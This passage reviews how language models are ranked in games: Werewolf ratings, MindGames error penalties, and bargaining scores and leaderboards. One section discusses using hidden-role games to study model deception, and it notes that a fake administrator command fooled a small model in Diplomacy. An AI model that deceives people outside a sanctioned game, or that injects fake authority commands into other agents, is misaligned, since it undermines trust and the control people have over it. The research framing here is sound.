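Gemini 3 Pro Preview is first by both measures. Its rating is slightly above zero, probably because of the adjustment for noise. Second through fourth place are less certain, and the two Grok models are nearly tied. The Elo ratings span only 151 points, compared with 1,325 in chess. Even so, when one of Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 mini wins and the other loses, Gemini should be the winner about 70% of the time, which is a lot for one player among eight.

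The organisers also split each rating by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning do worse as the Seer, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that these models cannot share what they know without making other players distrust them. The models might equally be investigating the wrong players, and the ratings don't show which explanation is right. GPT-5 mini does badly in every role. Both Gemini models supposedly contribute positively in all roles, but that is hard to reconcile with Gemini 3 Flash Preview's overall rating, which is below zero.

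Two voting methods, Copeland's method and Ranked Pairs, put the models in the same order as the ratings. Both treat each game's result as a ballot that ranks the winning side's models above the losing side's. Copeland's method counts how many rivals a model beats more often than it loses to them, and the scores run from seven for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to zero for GPT-5 mini. Ranked Pairs builds an order from the margins by which models beat each other. The agreement shows that the order does not depend on the formula, but every method uses the same games, so it is not independent confirmation.

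The rock-paper-scissors cycles in samples of 1,000 games are probably due to chance, since the full record has none and random resamples of the same size average only 0.047. If each model holds one seat per game, 1,000 games provide roughly 430 results for each pair of models, which leaves a margin of error of almost five percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash Preview should beat Claude Opus 4.5 only 52% of the time, so either could easily come out ahead in a sample of that size, and a few such reversals are enough to create a cycle.

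The Werewolf ranking of these eight models is closer to their chess ranking (rank correlation 0.62) than to their poker ranking (0.21). This is surprising for a game of conversation and hidden roles, but eight models are too few to conclude much.

### Which models make good teammates

The organisers tried to measure teamwork directly. They began with pairs of models, counting one pair as beating another when both of its members won and both members of the other pair lost. The ranking of the 28 pairs was inconclusive, with several ties, including one among the top three. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that missing data may be the reason, since 368 of the 756 comparisons had no data. But 336 of these could never have been filled, because the two pairs share a model. Only 32 of the remaining 420 were missing, so closely matched pairs are a more likely explanation.

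They then asked what happens to a team when one model takes another's place. V(C) is the share of games won by the group C, meaning the models that fill a particular role, such as the two Werewolves. The substitution index for models a and b is the average, over all groups that contain a, of

V(C) − V(C with b in place of a)

If a pair of Werewolves wins 40% of its games, and 46% after b replaces a, this difference is −6 points. Under the printed definition, a negative index therefore means that the replacement helps. But in the accompanying text, positive values favour the replacement, and the published conclusions presumably follow the text.

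By those conclusions, adding Gemini 3 Pro Preview improves the team in every role, whichever model it replaces. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 also improve the team unless they replace Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT-5 mini and both Grok models are weak teammates, and the results for the two Claude models vary with the role.

This index is useful for choosing a team, but it does not really measure cooperation, because a strong player raises its team's win rate even if it ignores everyone else. For the Seer and the Doctor, the group has only one member, so the index only compares win rates. A pair of Werewolves winning more often than its members' results with other partners would predict would be evidence of cooperation.

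Plomecka and colleagues avoid the problem in the November 2026 leaderboard. Its ten games do not include Werewolf, and in its two team games each team consists of copies of one model, so a win can be credited entirely to that model.

### Why behaviour was a poor guide

Since a win depends on so many players, a direct measure of good play would help. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several, but models with clearly different ratings scored nearly the same on them.

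Survival of the key roles was around 50% for most models. Survival is also a doubtful measure, because a Seer who exposes a Werewolf and dies the next night may have won the game for the village. Precision in identifying other players' roles was about 65% for every model, and all of them scored close to the maximum for successful voting. Players have usually agreed on a target by the time they vote. A Villager who votes differently looks suspicious, and a Werewolf may vote against its own partner to stay hidden, so a vote reflects the group's decision and is weak evidence of what the player had worked out. The margin and speed of victory also hardly varied between models.

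Votes can be a better measure of a model's deduction when it has no reason to fit in with the other players. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) gave models 51 recorded matches between people, with 484 votes and 5,130 guesses about players' identities. Models trained on expert play were clearly better than their untrained versions at telling which side a player was on, and some were better than people. Every model judged the same situations, and its answers could not draw suspicion or change the game. The test measures deduction but not persuasion, which a Werewolf needs to win.

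### Is it a safe place to study deception?

Kelly presents Werewolf as a secure environment for safety research, where researchers can test a model's ability to deceive and to detect deception without real-world consequences. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025), a thesis on the related game Secret Hitler, argues that deception is difficult to measure in uncontrolled environments. In Werewolf, researchers know every player's role, so they know that a Werewolf's claim to be the Seer is false, and they can compare the claim with the private reasoning the model wrote before making it.

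A model that often wins as a Werewolf can keep its role hidden for several rounds while other models question it, which a developer would want to know. But winning is weak evidence of whether the model would deceive anyone unprompted. The harness assigns it the role of a Werewolf and tells it to put its team's victory first, which in this game amounts to an instruction to mislead the village. The prompts in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) are more explicit, directing the Werewolf to choose a role as a disguise and another player to cast suspicion on. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a player can do well while being honest, so its lies are better evidence of its inclinations.

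A poor record as a Werewolf is just as hard to interpret. The model may be unable to lie convincingly, or its training may have made it reluctant to lie even in a game. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model can't deceive, because a different prompt might remove the reluctance.

Werewolves can also win without skilful deception. They may happen to kill the Seer on the first night, or the village may vote out its own members without much encouragement. Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, argues that in a game with two sides a model can do well by picking up suspicious wording, without thinking about what the other players want. To test this, Mittal added a Jester, who wins by being voted out. In 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3, the Jester won 60% to 70% of the time and the Werewolves never more than 20%. In most of GPT-4.1's games, the Werewolves voted the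 Jester out on the first day. The sample is small, the models are older than Game Arena's, and any third side would take some wins from the other two. Still, voting for the Jester plainly shows a failure to consider its aims, which the ordinary game would not have exposed.

The players that a model has to persuade on Game Arena are also language models. In Diplomacy, a fake command from an administrator worked on a small model far better than any argument. A model that found a similar trick as a werewolf would rise in the ranking without becoming more convincing to people, so measuring how well it persuades people would require human players in the village. To test whether a model is willing to deceive, researchers would need a game that it could win honestly but more easily by lying.

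## MindGames: when a ranking measures errors instead of strategy

A model that repeatedly gives unreadable answers in Game Arena's Werewolf loses only its turn, but in Secret Mafia, a similar game in the 2025 MindGames competition, a player who cast two invalid votes in a row was removed from the game. Because of penalties like this, mistakes decided many MindGames matches before the players had used much strategy. The organisers published detailed error counts, so readers can check how much this affected each ranking.

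### Who entered and how the server matched them

MindGames was part of NeurIPS, one of the main academic conferences on AI. Unlike Game Arena, which ranks models, it ranked agents, each consisting of a model and any instructions, software or extra training a team added. 76 teams submitted 944 agents, many of them successive versions of the same design. *Neurips 2025 Competition (Call for Participation)* (Yao, 2025) describes two divisions. The open division allowed any model, while the efficient division allowed only open models with at most 8 billion parameters, so that teams with little computing power could compete.

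The games ran on a public platform that Guertler, Cheng and colleagues had built for text games between models and people (*TextArena*, 2025). From 7 July to 7 October 2025, agents joined a queue and the server matched them with each other. The organisers added some agents of their own to keep the queue moving, but entrants could inflate their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak ones. For the final stage, from 24 October to 10 November, the organisers reset all ratings and matched the teams' agents mainly with each other. To qualify for the final ranking, an agent needed at least 50 games of Secret Mafia, or at least 30 of each of the other three games.

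### TrueSkill

The server rated agents with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers developed for online video games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, present it as a generalisation of Elo that can handle teams and games with more than two players. It describes a player's skill with two numbers, a best estimate μ and an uncertainty σ. A newcomer starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.3. Players also perform better on some days than on others, and the system gives this variation a standard deviation β, normally 25/6. The chance that A beats B is then

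P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the system is already fairly sure of both players' skills, a lead of five points means a win about 80% of the time. For a team, it adds up the performances of the members.

After each game, the estimates are adjusted to fit the result, with larger changes when the result is surprising or the player's skill is still uncertain. If one newcomer beats another, the winner's μ rises from 25 to about 29, the loser's falls to about 21, and σ falls from 8.3 to 7.2 for both.

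The organisers had good reason to require a minimum number of games. In the open division of Codenames, the six highest ratings belonged to agents that had played five games or fewer, including one rated 31.4 after a single win. Microsoft addressed this problem by ranking players on μ − 3σ. With a σ of 6.7, that agent would have scored 11.3, while the best agent with enough games would have scored 26.2.

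Playing more games doesn't remove the effect of errors on the ranking, because TrueSkill uses only the order in which players or teams finish. A first-turn win because the opponent misplaced a bracket counts as much as a win over the same opponent after nine hard rounds.

### Four games and four penalties

In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide 20 units among three fields. Whoever has more units on a field takes it, and whoever takes more fields wins the round.

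In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, three players talked and then each chose whether to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. Two players who cooperate with each other get three points each, and two who defect get one each. If only one defects, that player gets five and the other gets nothing. The player with the highest total wins. A player who always defects can lose, because the other two can cooperate with each other and defect against that player, earning four points each per round while the constant defector earns two.

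Codenames has two teams of two and a board of 25 words. One member of each team knows which words belong to the team and gives a one-word clue, and the other guesses the team's words. A clue may not contain any word on the board. Secret Mafia is a small version of Werewolf, with two Mafia members, a Doctor, a Detective and two ordinary Villagers.

The table gives the share of games in which at least one player made a recorded error.

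| Game | Consequence of an error | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Two invalid answers in a row lose the game | 16.5% of 7,828 | 8.5% of 1,491 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | The server enters "cooperate" | 0.0% of 6,544 | 0.0% of 1,012 |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game at once | 85.4% of 5,603 | 38.6% of 879 |
| Secret Mafia | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the server corrects invalid Doctor and Detective actions | 77.9% of 5,332 | 50.3% of 882 |

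Across both stages, errors affected about 15% of the 9,319 Blotto games, 79% of the 6,482 Codenames games and 74% of the 6,214 Secret Mafia games. Errors were much less common in the final stage, partly because only the better teams reached it.

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma comes from the penalty and does not prove that the agents made no mistakes. An agent that gives an unreadable answer counts as cooperating with everyone, so an opponent who defects gets five points instead of perhaps one. The error statistics do not include this mistake. The organisers acknowledge that the rule partly explains the zero. They also released the agents' original answers, so other researchers could count these mistakes.

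### How a mistake becomes an opponent's win

Suppose two players are equally good at strategy, but one breaks the required format in 30% of games and forfeits them. That player wins half of the remaining 70%, or 35% of all games, and its opponent wins 65%. On the Elo scale, that result looks like a 108-point difference in skill. To win half of all games, the player that forfeits would have to win 71% of the games it completes, which requires being about 159 points better at strategy.

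Errors can also hide a real difference in strategy. If each player independently breaks the format in 30% of games, only 49% of games are free of errors. A player who wins 70% of those games and half of the games that errors decide wins about 60% overall.

In an extreme case from the efficient division's Blotto games, the agent from a team called Corleone won 73 of its 183 games, or 40%. Of those wins, 71 were forfeits by Odyssean's agent, which broke the rules in 77 of its 79 games. Corleone's agent won only two of its other 112 games. TrueSkill limited how much the forfeits raised Corleone's rating, because Odyssean's rating fell so low that beating it added little.

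In the team games, a forfeit can also hurt players who did nothing wrong. A Secret Mafia game starts with two Mafia members against four others, and the Mafia wins when the sides are equal in number. If the Mafia kills someone on the first night and a Villager is then removed for casting two invalid votes, two players remain on each side, and the other villagers lose before they have a chance to expose anyone.

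### Which rankings to trust

The organisers consider the rankings for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma the most reliable. They say the Codenames ranking reflects both strategy and error avoidance, while the Secret Mafia ranking mainly measures how well an agent survived other agents' failures. As a rule of thumb, they propose distrusting a ranking when more than about 30% of games contain an error and games that end early typically last less than half the normal length. Secret Mafia games cut short by errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with eight to twelve for a normal game.

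The Blotto ranking is sound at the top. The three best agents in the efficient division caused no errors in 446 games, and their opponents caused only six, so their order must come from their play. The Corleone case shows that a low average can hide an agent with hardly any real wins.

Codenames is the clearest example of errors changing the ranking. The STARS team's agent gave an illegal clue in 17 of its 69 games and won 41% of all its games. If it had won half of those 17, its win rate would have been 53%, close to the 57% and 58% of the other two agents in the efficient division's top three across Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames.

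The verdict on Secret Mafia may be too simple. In the efficient division, errors occurred in nearly every game, but one agent made most of them. The game counts of the seven qualifying agents add up to exactly the number of seats in 133 games. The agent from the team Order of the Phoenix played in 132 of those games and made an error in 111, so the other agents all faced much the same disruption. The top three agents made errors in 4 of 130, 10 of 132 and 0 of 106 games, and won 73%, 64% and 46%. The agent with no errors came third, so avoiding errors can't explain the order at the top. But so many games ended early that it is equally hard to attribute the order to skill at deduction.

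The organisers recommend that future competitions report error-free games separately and count the forfeits by each agent and by its opponents. A ranking based only on error-free games would also be biased, because it would leave out many of the defeats of an agent that makes more mistakes when it is losing.

### What the winning teams built

Teams improved their agents mainly by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples from the games, or by scaffolding, which is software around the model that tracks the state of the game, runs calculations or checks an answer before sending it. Fine-tuned agents took four of the six top-three places in the efficient division. In the open division, agents with no special training took five of the six, using larger models with detailed prompts or scaffolding.

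The exception was the team In2AI, which came first in both divisions for the three games other than Secret Mafia with a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its training penalised invalid answers and ignored moves that a later error had made impossible to judge, such as a good clue followed by a teammate's unreadable guess. In the open division, In2AI averaged 38.0 across the three games, just ahead of an agent based on GPT-5 with 37.1. As with the small model that learned chess, specialised training made up for a great deal of size. The GPT-5 agent had slightly higher ratings in Blotto and Codenames, so In2AI's lead came entirely from the prisoner's dilemma. In2AI had also used GPT-5 as a practice opponent, so its agent may have learned that model's habits.

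Scaffolding made a large difference for some agents. One team's Secret Mafia agent, based on GPT-5-mini, won 15% of its test games with a minimal prompt and 32% with strategic advice in the prompt. It won 70% when the team used one model call to assess the situation and another to choose the action. Judging by the percentages, each version played only about 20 games, but a rise from three wins to 14 is unlikely to be due to chance.

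Adding software to an agent can also make it worse. The team RLGaming gave its Secret Mafia agent a memory of what each player had said, and its win rate fell from 25% to 17%. These figures seem to be 15 and 10 wins in 60 games, so the drop may be due to chance, although another team's agent also did worse with a different kind of memory. After RLGaming fine-tuned the model on games played by a stronger model, the agent with memory won 45% of its games.

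### Ranking a model or ranking an entry

A team's rank in MindGames therefore reflects its whole design. On Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave every model the same harness, which may suit some models better than others. MindGames let each team find the conditions that suited its model, so we can't tell how much of a team's rank comes from the model and how much from the engineering.

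Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, measured how much a model gains from a legality check alone. For each game, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program to tell legal moves from illegal ones and revised it after failed trial runs. During play, the program rejected any illegal move and prompted the model for another. In tests on 145 TextArena games, no illegal moves remained.

Over 40 matches in each of 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the checker won 64.8% of its matches against the same model without it. Against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, it won 56.3% and lost 38.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no checker, so this result doesn't show that the smaller model is the better strategist, although Lou and colleagues present it as a smaller model outperforming a larger one. They also removed lists of legal moves from some games, which made a checker more useful than it would be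 in a harness that provides them. Giving both models a checker would allow a better comparison of strategy.

### Whether following the rules is part of the skill

Someone could reasonably object that a player who can't follow the rules is a bad player and deserves a low ranking. This objection is convincing when the rule is part of what makes the game difficult. Codenames is hard because the clue must point to several words without using any of them, so a player who gives one of those words as its clue has failed at the task itself. The objection is also convincing when a model will act without anyone checking its answers, because an invalid command could then do harm.

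The objection is much weaker for notation errors. If a model divides its 20 units well but misplaces a bracket, a few lines of code could catch the mistake. Anyone who uses the model in a product can add such a check, but no simple check will fix a bad plan.

By this standard, Codenames errors should count more than errors in the other games. In the final stage, every recorded Codenames error broke a rule of the game, while about 90% of Blotto errors and 80% of Secret Mafia errors were answers that the server could not read. Some of the remaining errors reveal a weakness in play. In 45 Secret Mafia games, for instance, a player tried to protect someone who had already left the game.

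Even a deserved loss is poor evidence of the winner's skill. Corleone got 71 free wins because Odyssean's agent could not follow the Blotto format, and those wins show almost nothing about how well Corleone's agent divides its units. The same problem affects the skill profiles that Guertler and colleagues derive from the ratings. A model's score for a skill such as bluffing or persuasion is a weighted average of its ratings in games that supposedly require that skill, so an agent could score high for bluffing because its opponents kept forfeiting.

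Some mistakes are hard to classify because they are legal moves that lose the game. Guertler and colleagues noticed that reasoning models sometimes reveal their cards or roles, and several MindGames teams found that their Mafia agents exposed themselves by including private reasoning in public messages. The team Tungsten prevented this by having the model write its reasoning in a separate block that the other players never saw. Game Arena's Werewolf harness separates reasoning from speech for every model, so a model that reveals its role in MindGames might not do so there.

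## Bargaining: ranking by wins when both sides can gain

In the prisoner's dilemma at MindGames, players could gain by cooperating, but only the player with the highest total won. The same conflict arises in Game Arena's bargaining game, where two models divide items that they value differently. A good division benefits both models, but the leaderboard counts only wins, draws and losses.

### Dividing the items

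Researchers used this game to study negotiation programs before Game Arena adopted it. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (2023) calls it "Deal or No Deal". Both players see a pool of books, hats and basketballs, and each has private values for them. In Game Arena's version, as Plomecka and colleagues describe it, the models take turns, and each turn a model either proposes a division by listing the items it would keep or accepts the other's latest offer. The models can also send each other messages. If they agree before the turn limit, each scores the total of its private values for the items it gets. Otherwise, both score zero.

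In Softmax's *Negotiation Games*, a contest built on a similar game, the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player.

| Item | Number | Value of each to A | Value of each to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Hat | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ball | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The next table gives some possible outcomes. Its last column assumes that the player with more points wins.

| A keeps | B keeps | A's points | B's points | Total | Result |
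|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, 3 balls | 2 books | 10 | 6 | 16 | A wins |
| Hat, 2 balls | 2 books, 1 ball | 8 | 7 | 15 | A wins |
| 3 balls | 2 books, hat | 6 | 7 | 13 | B wins |
| 3 balls, 1 book | 1 book, hat | 6 | 4 | 10 | A wins |
| No deal | No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Draw |

The total is highest when each item goes to the player who values it more, but neither player knows at the start which player that is. B's offers and messages are A's only evidence that B wants the books, and B has a reason to hide this. If A believes that B cares most about the balls, B can present giving them up as a concession and ask for something in return.

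### When a good deal counts as a loss

Plomecka and colleagues record every bargaining game as a win, a draw or a loss, as in chess. They don't give the rule that turns two payoffs into one of these results, or say whether the prompt tells the models to earn as many points as possible or to earn more than the opponent. The table uses the simplest rule, which counts equal payoffs, including zero each, as a draw.

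Under that rule, the results have little to do with how well the players bargained. A earns 6 points in both the third and fourth divisions, but loses the third and wins the fourth. The only difference is that in the fourth it also takes a book worth nothing to it. B loses with 7 points in the second division and with 4 in the fourth, and both losses count the same in the rating.

B would also do better by refusing. If B accepts the 6–4 division, it earns 4 points but loses the game, which counts as 0 in the rating. If B refuses every offer until time runs out, it earns no points but draws, which counts as 0.5. The same is true of the 8–7 division, which any sensible person in B's place would accept.

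In practice B doesn't know A's values, so it can't be sure who is ahead. A player who cares only about the rating should accept an offer if it is more likely to be ahead than behind. But an opponent with the same aim would propose only divisions that probably put the opponent ahead, so an offer suggests that the player receiving it is behind. Two such players would rarely agree on anything except an equal result.

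The published results don't establish that models refuse deals for this reason, and a model playing to earn points would not. The effect of ranking by wins depends on the prompt. If the prompt is to earn as many points as possible, a model that accepts 4 points loses rating for following its instructions. If the prompt is to beat the opponent, refusing is good play, but the game is then in effect zero-sum and no longer tests whether models can find a deal that suits both sides.

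Organisers could keep a ranking based on wins and remove the incentive to refuse. They could compare two models that each played the same position against the same third model, instead of comparing the two players at the table. A model that refused and got nothing would then lose to one that accepted 4 points. Bridge tournaments compare players in a similar way, by giving the same cards to several tables.

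### The ratings of November 2026

By November 2026, the 39 models had played 28,326 bargaining games, about 40 for each pair. The table shows the top six models and some of the others, with their chess rankings for comparison.

| Rank | Model | Rating | 95% interval | Rank in chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 | 303 to 331 | 1 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 | 274 | 266 to 282 | 9 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 252 | 243 to 263 | 8 |
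| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 246 | 235 to 256 | 3 |
| 5 | Gemini 4 Argon | 244 | 234 to 254 | 5 |
| 6 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 243 | 234 to 252 | 22 |
| 10 | Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 220 | 211 to 229 | 27 |
| 16 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 208 | 198 to 218 | 2 |
| 19 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 188 | 178 to 198 | 36 |
| 26 | Grok 4.7 | 163 | 150 to 175 | 19 |
| 30 | Claude Opus 5 | 152 | 141 to 164 | 26 |
| 33 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 142 | 127 to 156 | 6 |
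| 39 | GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | −38 to 39 | 35 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly first, while the models in third to sixth place are too close to rank. The bargaining ranking is closer to the chess ranking (rank correlation 0.62 across the 39 models) than the poker ranking is. But some newer models do worse than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5 is well behind Claude Opus 4.7, and Grok 4.7 is well behind Grok 4.20 Reasoning, although both newer models are stronger at chess. They may be worse negotiators, or they may accept deals that are good for them but better for the opponent. Each model's average score in points would help distinguish these explanations.

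The bargaining ratings span 317 points, compared with 1,648 in chess. Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 86% against GPT-5.4 mini at bargaining, whereas the chess ratings imply odds of about 13,000 to 1 in favor of the first-place model over the last.

Draws are one likely reason. In the 22 games that Plomecka and colleagues report between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude won two, lost eight and drew 12. Suppose half of all games are draws whatever the players' skill. A model that wins three-quarters of the rest then scores 62.5% overall and leads by 89 rating points. Without the draws, it would score 75% and lead by 191. Results from one pair of models can't establish how common draws are in the whole tournament, and the totals count failed negotiations and deals with equal payoffs together as draws.

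A weak bargainer can also refuse a bad deal, a protection that a weak chess player lacks. If a failed negotiation counts as a draw, a program that refused every offer would draw every game. The formula would give it a rating of roughly 185, in the middle of the table and ahead of Claude Opus 5, although it would never earn a point.

As in poker, luck compresses the ratings further. Some sets of private values favour one side, and the first player to make an offer has a small advantage. Game Arena swaps the models' positions here too. When Plomecka and colleagues accounted for this pairing of games, the uncertainty in bargaining results shrank by about 12%, so the values and positions evidently influence who wins. Averaging over both positions is fair to each model, but games decided by the values still pull all scores toward 50%.

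The games are also short, averaging about four turns per player compared with 42 in chess, so players have fewer chances to make a mistake. This is probably a minor factor, because Four in a Row takes fewer than 12 turns per player and its ratings still span almost 1,000 points.

### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

Game Arena compares different models under the same instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a large competition, run from MIT, that ranked instructions instead. Entrants wrote prompts telling an AI agent how to negotiate, and the agents negotiated with each other on their own. To compare styles, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised dominance, and scored warmth in a similar way.

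They found that warmth was crucial to success. They compare this to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, in which the programs that did well at the iterated prisoner's dilemma were "nice", meaning that they never defected first. Dominance helped agents get more out of the deals they reached but had no significant effect on other outcomes.

Negotiation researchers distinguish between creating value, which raises the total, and claiming value, which means taking a larger share of the total for oneself. In the example with books and hats, moving from the 6–4 division to the 10–6 division creates six points. Moving from there to the 8–7 division gives B one more point, but A loses two. A dominant agent may be good at claiming value but no better than others at creating it. It may also fail to reach some deals, and a measure based only on completed deals leaves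 those failures out. The agent can therefore rank high by its share of each deal but much lower by the points it gets over all its negotiations.

Warmth correlated with success, but it may not have been the cause, because people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The scores also describe the wording of the prompt, and an agent doesn't always follow its prompt. A stronger test would add a few warm sentences to a randomly chosen half of the prompts. Dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes, but it may still have affected them.

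The investment firm Paradigm has a smaller contest in which entrants write a strategy prompt for the game with books, hats and balls. The agent plays ten games against a fixed baseline and is ranked by its mean score, so refusing a reasonable offer never helps. The leader has a mean score of 93.4% after 61 attempts, and third place has 91.3% after six. If only an entrant's best attempt counts, luck could greatly affect the result of 61 attempts at a ten-game test. An entrant can also learn how the single opponent plays.

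### Prices, business cases and markets

A win combines several things that a study can measure separately. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) measures them separately in price negotiations. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller has a private minimum. If the maximum is 100 and the minimum is 60, a sale creates a total gain of 40, whatever the price. At a price of 70, the buyer gets 30 of that, or 75%, and the seller gets 10.

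In the study, five leading models played a round robin of 15,000 negotiations, with each model playing both buyer and seller. The study scores each model on its share of the gain, how often it reaches a deal, and whether it keeps to its own limit. A buyer who pays more than its maximum has reached a deal but would have been better off walking away. The deal rate is informative only when the buyer's maximum is above the seller's minimum, since otherwise the right outcome is no deal.

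Price negotiations are simpler than dividing items because the total gain doesn't depend on the price. Once the two sides agree, the price only determines how they split that gain, so comparing their shares is a reasonable way to score the negotiation. When dividing items such as books and hats, two models can reach a deal every time and still miss out on much of what they could have gained.

*PieArena* (2026), by researchers at Yale and elsewhere, tests models on negotiation cases like those taught in business schools. The models play people as well as each other, so the ranking can be compared with human performance, which Game Arena's bargaining ratings don't allow. OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers chose to represent the leading models, matched or outperformed trained business-school students. This result is much more informative than a lead over other models, though students in a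 classroom exercise have less at stake than people negotiating for themselves.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) compares language models with specialised software. It first ranked nine negotiation programs in a market with many participants, under one balanced condition and two with scarce goods. Nine language models then negotiated one on one with three of these programs. Against the two strongest, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and better in none. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, was the partial exception, so the leading models of late 2026 might do better. As in chess and poker, a high rank among language models is little evidence of strength against a program built for the task.

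The study also argues that one-on-one negotiations are not enough to judge a negotiator, a limitation that applies to its own test of language models and to Game Arena. A player who refuses a deal in Game Arena gets nothing. In a market, the player can turn to someone else, and so can its opponent. Extreme demands may work against a partner who has no alternative but fail completely when there are rivals.

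### Which score to use

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Suppose three invented agents each negotiate ten times against similar opponents.

| | Hard bargainer | Balanced bargainer | Generous bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Own points per deal | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Opponent's points per deal | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| Score by wins, with draws as half | 75% | 5% | 0% |
| Own points per negotiation | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
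| Joint points per negotiation | 6.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 |

The hard bargainer has by far the most wins but earns the fewest points. The balanced one earns the most points for itself, and the generous one produces the most joint points and reaches the most deals.

The number of points an agent earns per negotiation is the most useful single score, because someone who sends an agent to negotiate for them mainly wants it to earn points. This score reflects the points lost when deals fail and gives no credit for harming the opponent. But scores are only comparable if the agents face similar items and opponents, because a model that happens to face opponents that concede more will earn more.

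Joint points matter more to the operator of a marketplace, who wants trades to benefit both sides. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* uses this measure when it reports that its best agents, playing with people, were as efficient as people trading with each other. However, an agent can give too much away and still reach a high joint total. The paper also draws on the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. That product is 60 for the 10–6 division, 56 for 8–7 and 24 for 6–4. It is zero if either side gets nothing, so it penalises very unequal deals that a simple total would accept.

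The share of deals reached is the weakest score on its own, because an agent can get 100% by accepting every offer. It is useful alongside the other scores because it helps explain low earnings, but it will no longer distinguish strong models if they nearly always reach a deal.

Even a ranking by own points depends on who else takes part. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, treat the choice of a model as a move in a larger game and look for its equilibria, in which nobody would gain by sending a different model. An invented case shows why this is useful. Two hard bargainers earn 2 points each because they seldom agree, and two soft ones earn 7 each. When a hard bargainer meets a soft one, it earns 8 and the soft one earns 4. If a share h of all opponents are hard, the average earnings are

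Hard: 2h + 8(1 − h)

Soft: 4h + 7(1 − h)

These are equal when h is one third. The hard bargainer earns more when fewer than a third of the opponents are hard, and the soft one earns more when the share is higher. At one third, both types average 6 points, one less than if everyone were soft. Ranking by wins would put the hard bargainer first whatever the mix, because it finishes ahead whenever it makes a deal with a soft one.

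## One rating for ten games: the Game Arena leaderboard of November 2026

Game Arena uses wins to give each model a single rating across ten games. Ranking by wins discards much of what happens in a negotiation, but it allows bargaining and chess to be scored in the same way. Plomecka and colleagues report the November 2026 ranking, which covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and draws on 147,015 episodes.

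### The ten games

The last column gives the distance in rating points between the best and worst model when each game has its own ranking.

| Game | How to win | Episodes | Rating span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Checkmate the king | 8,838 | 1,648 |
| Checkers | Capture or block all the opponent's pieces | 9,470 | 1,375 |
| Lines of Action | Join all one's own pieces into one group | 9,928 | 1,274 |
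| Four in a Row | Line up four tokens on an upright board | 15,256 | 995 |
| Dots and Boxes | Draw the last side of more boxes than the opponent | 12,020 | 907 |
| Word Association | Find the team's words from one-word clues | 9,612 | 706 |
| Dark Hex | Connect two sides of a board on which the opponent's stones are hidden | 12,314 | 544 |
| Coin Game | Collect coins in the team's colours | 11,319 | 514 |
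| Poker | Win chips over 100 hands | 29,932 | 439 |
| Bargaining | Divide items of private value | 28,326 | 317 |

In Dark Hex, a player discovers an opposing stone only by trying to place a stone on the same cell. Word Association is a version of Codenames. In the Coin Game, two copies of a model share a board, each with its own preferred colour. Coins in either partner's colour earn the team points and coins in other colours lose it points, but the partners can't send messages, so they coordinate by watching each other move. A second team plays on a separate board, and the team with the higher score wins.

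### Combining the results

The organisers reduce every episode to a win, a draw or a loss. They give each result in a game with N episodes a weight of 1/N, so that all ten games have the same total weight. One chess game therefore counts about 3.4 times as much as one 100-hand poker episode. A computer then finds the strengths that maximise

Σ (1/N) × [s log P + (1 − s) log(1 − P)]

The sum runs over all episodes, where s is the first model's score (1, ½ or 0) and P is its probability of winning under the Bradley–Terry model.

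The games have equal weight, but some affect the overall rating more than others. Suppose one model scores 95% against another at chess and 55% at bargaining. Its average is 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 points, and nearly all of that lead comes from chess. Games with little luck and few draws separate the models most, and the five games with the widest spans are all board games without hidden information.

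### Stopping when the order is clear

If every pair of models had played the maximum number of episodes, the ranking would have required 384,200. Game Arena avoids most of them with a scheduler, a program that runs about every four minutes and decides which pairs should play more. For each game separately, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and estimates how confident it can be about which of two models is stronger:

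q = Φ(|d| / σ)

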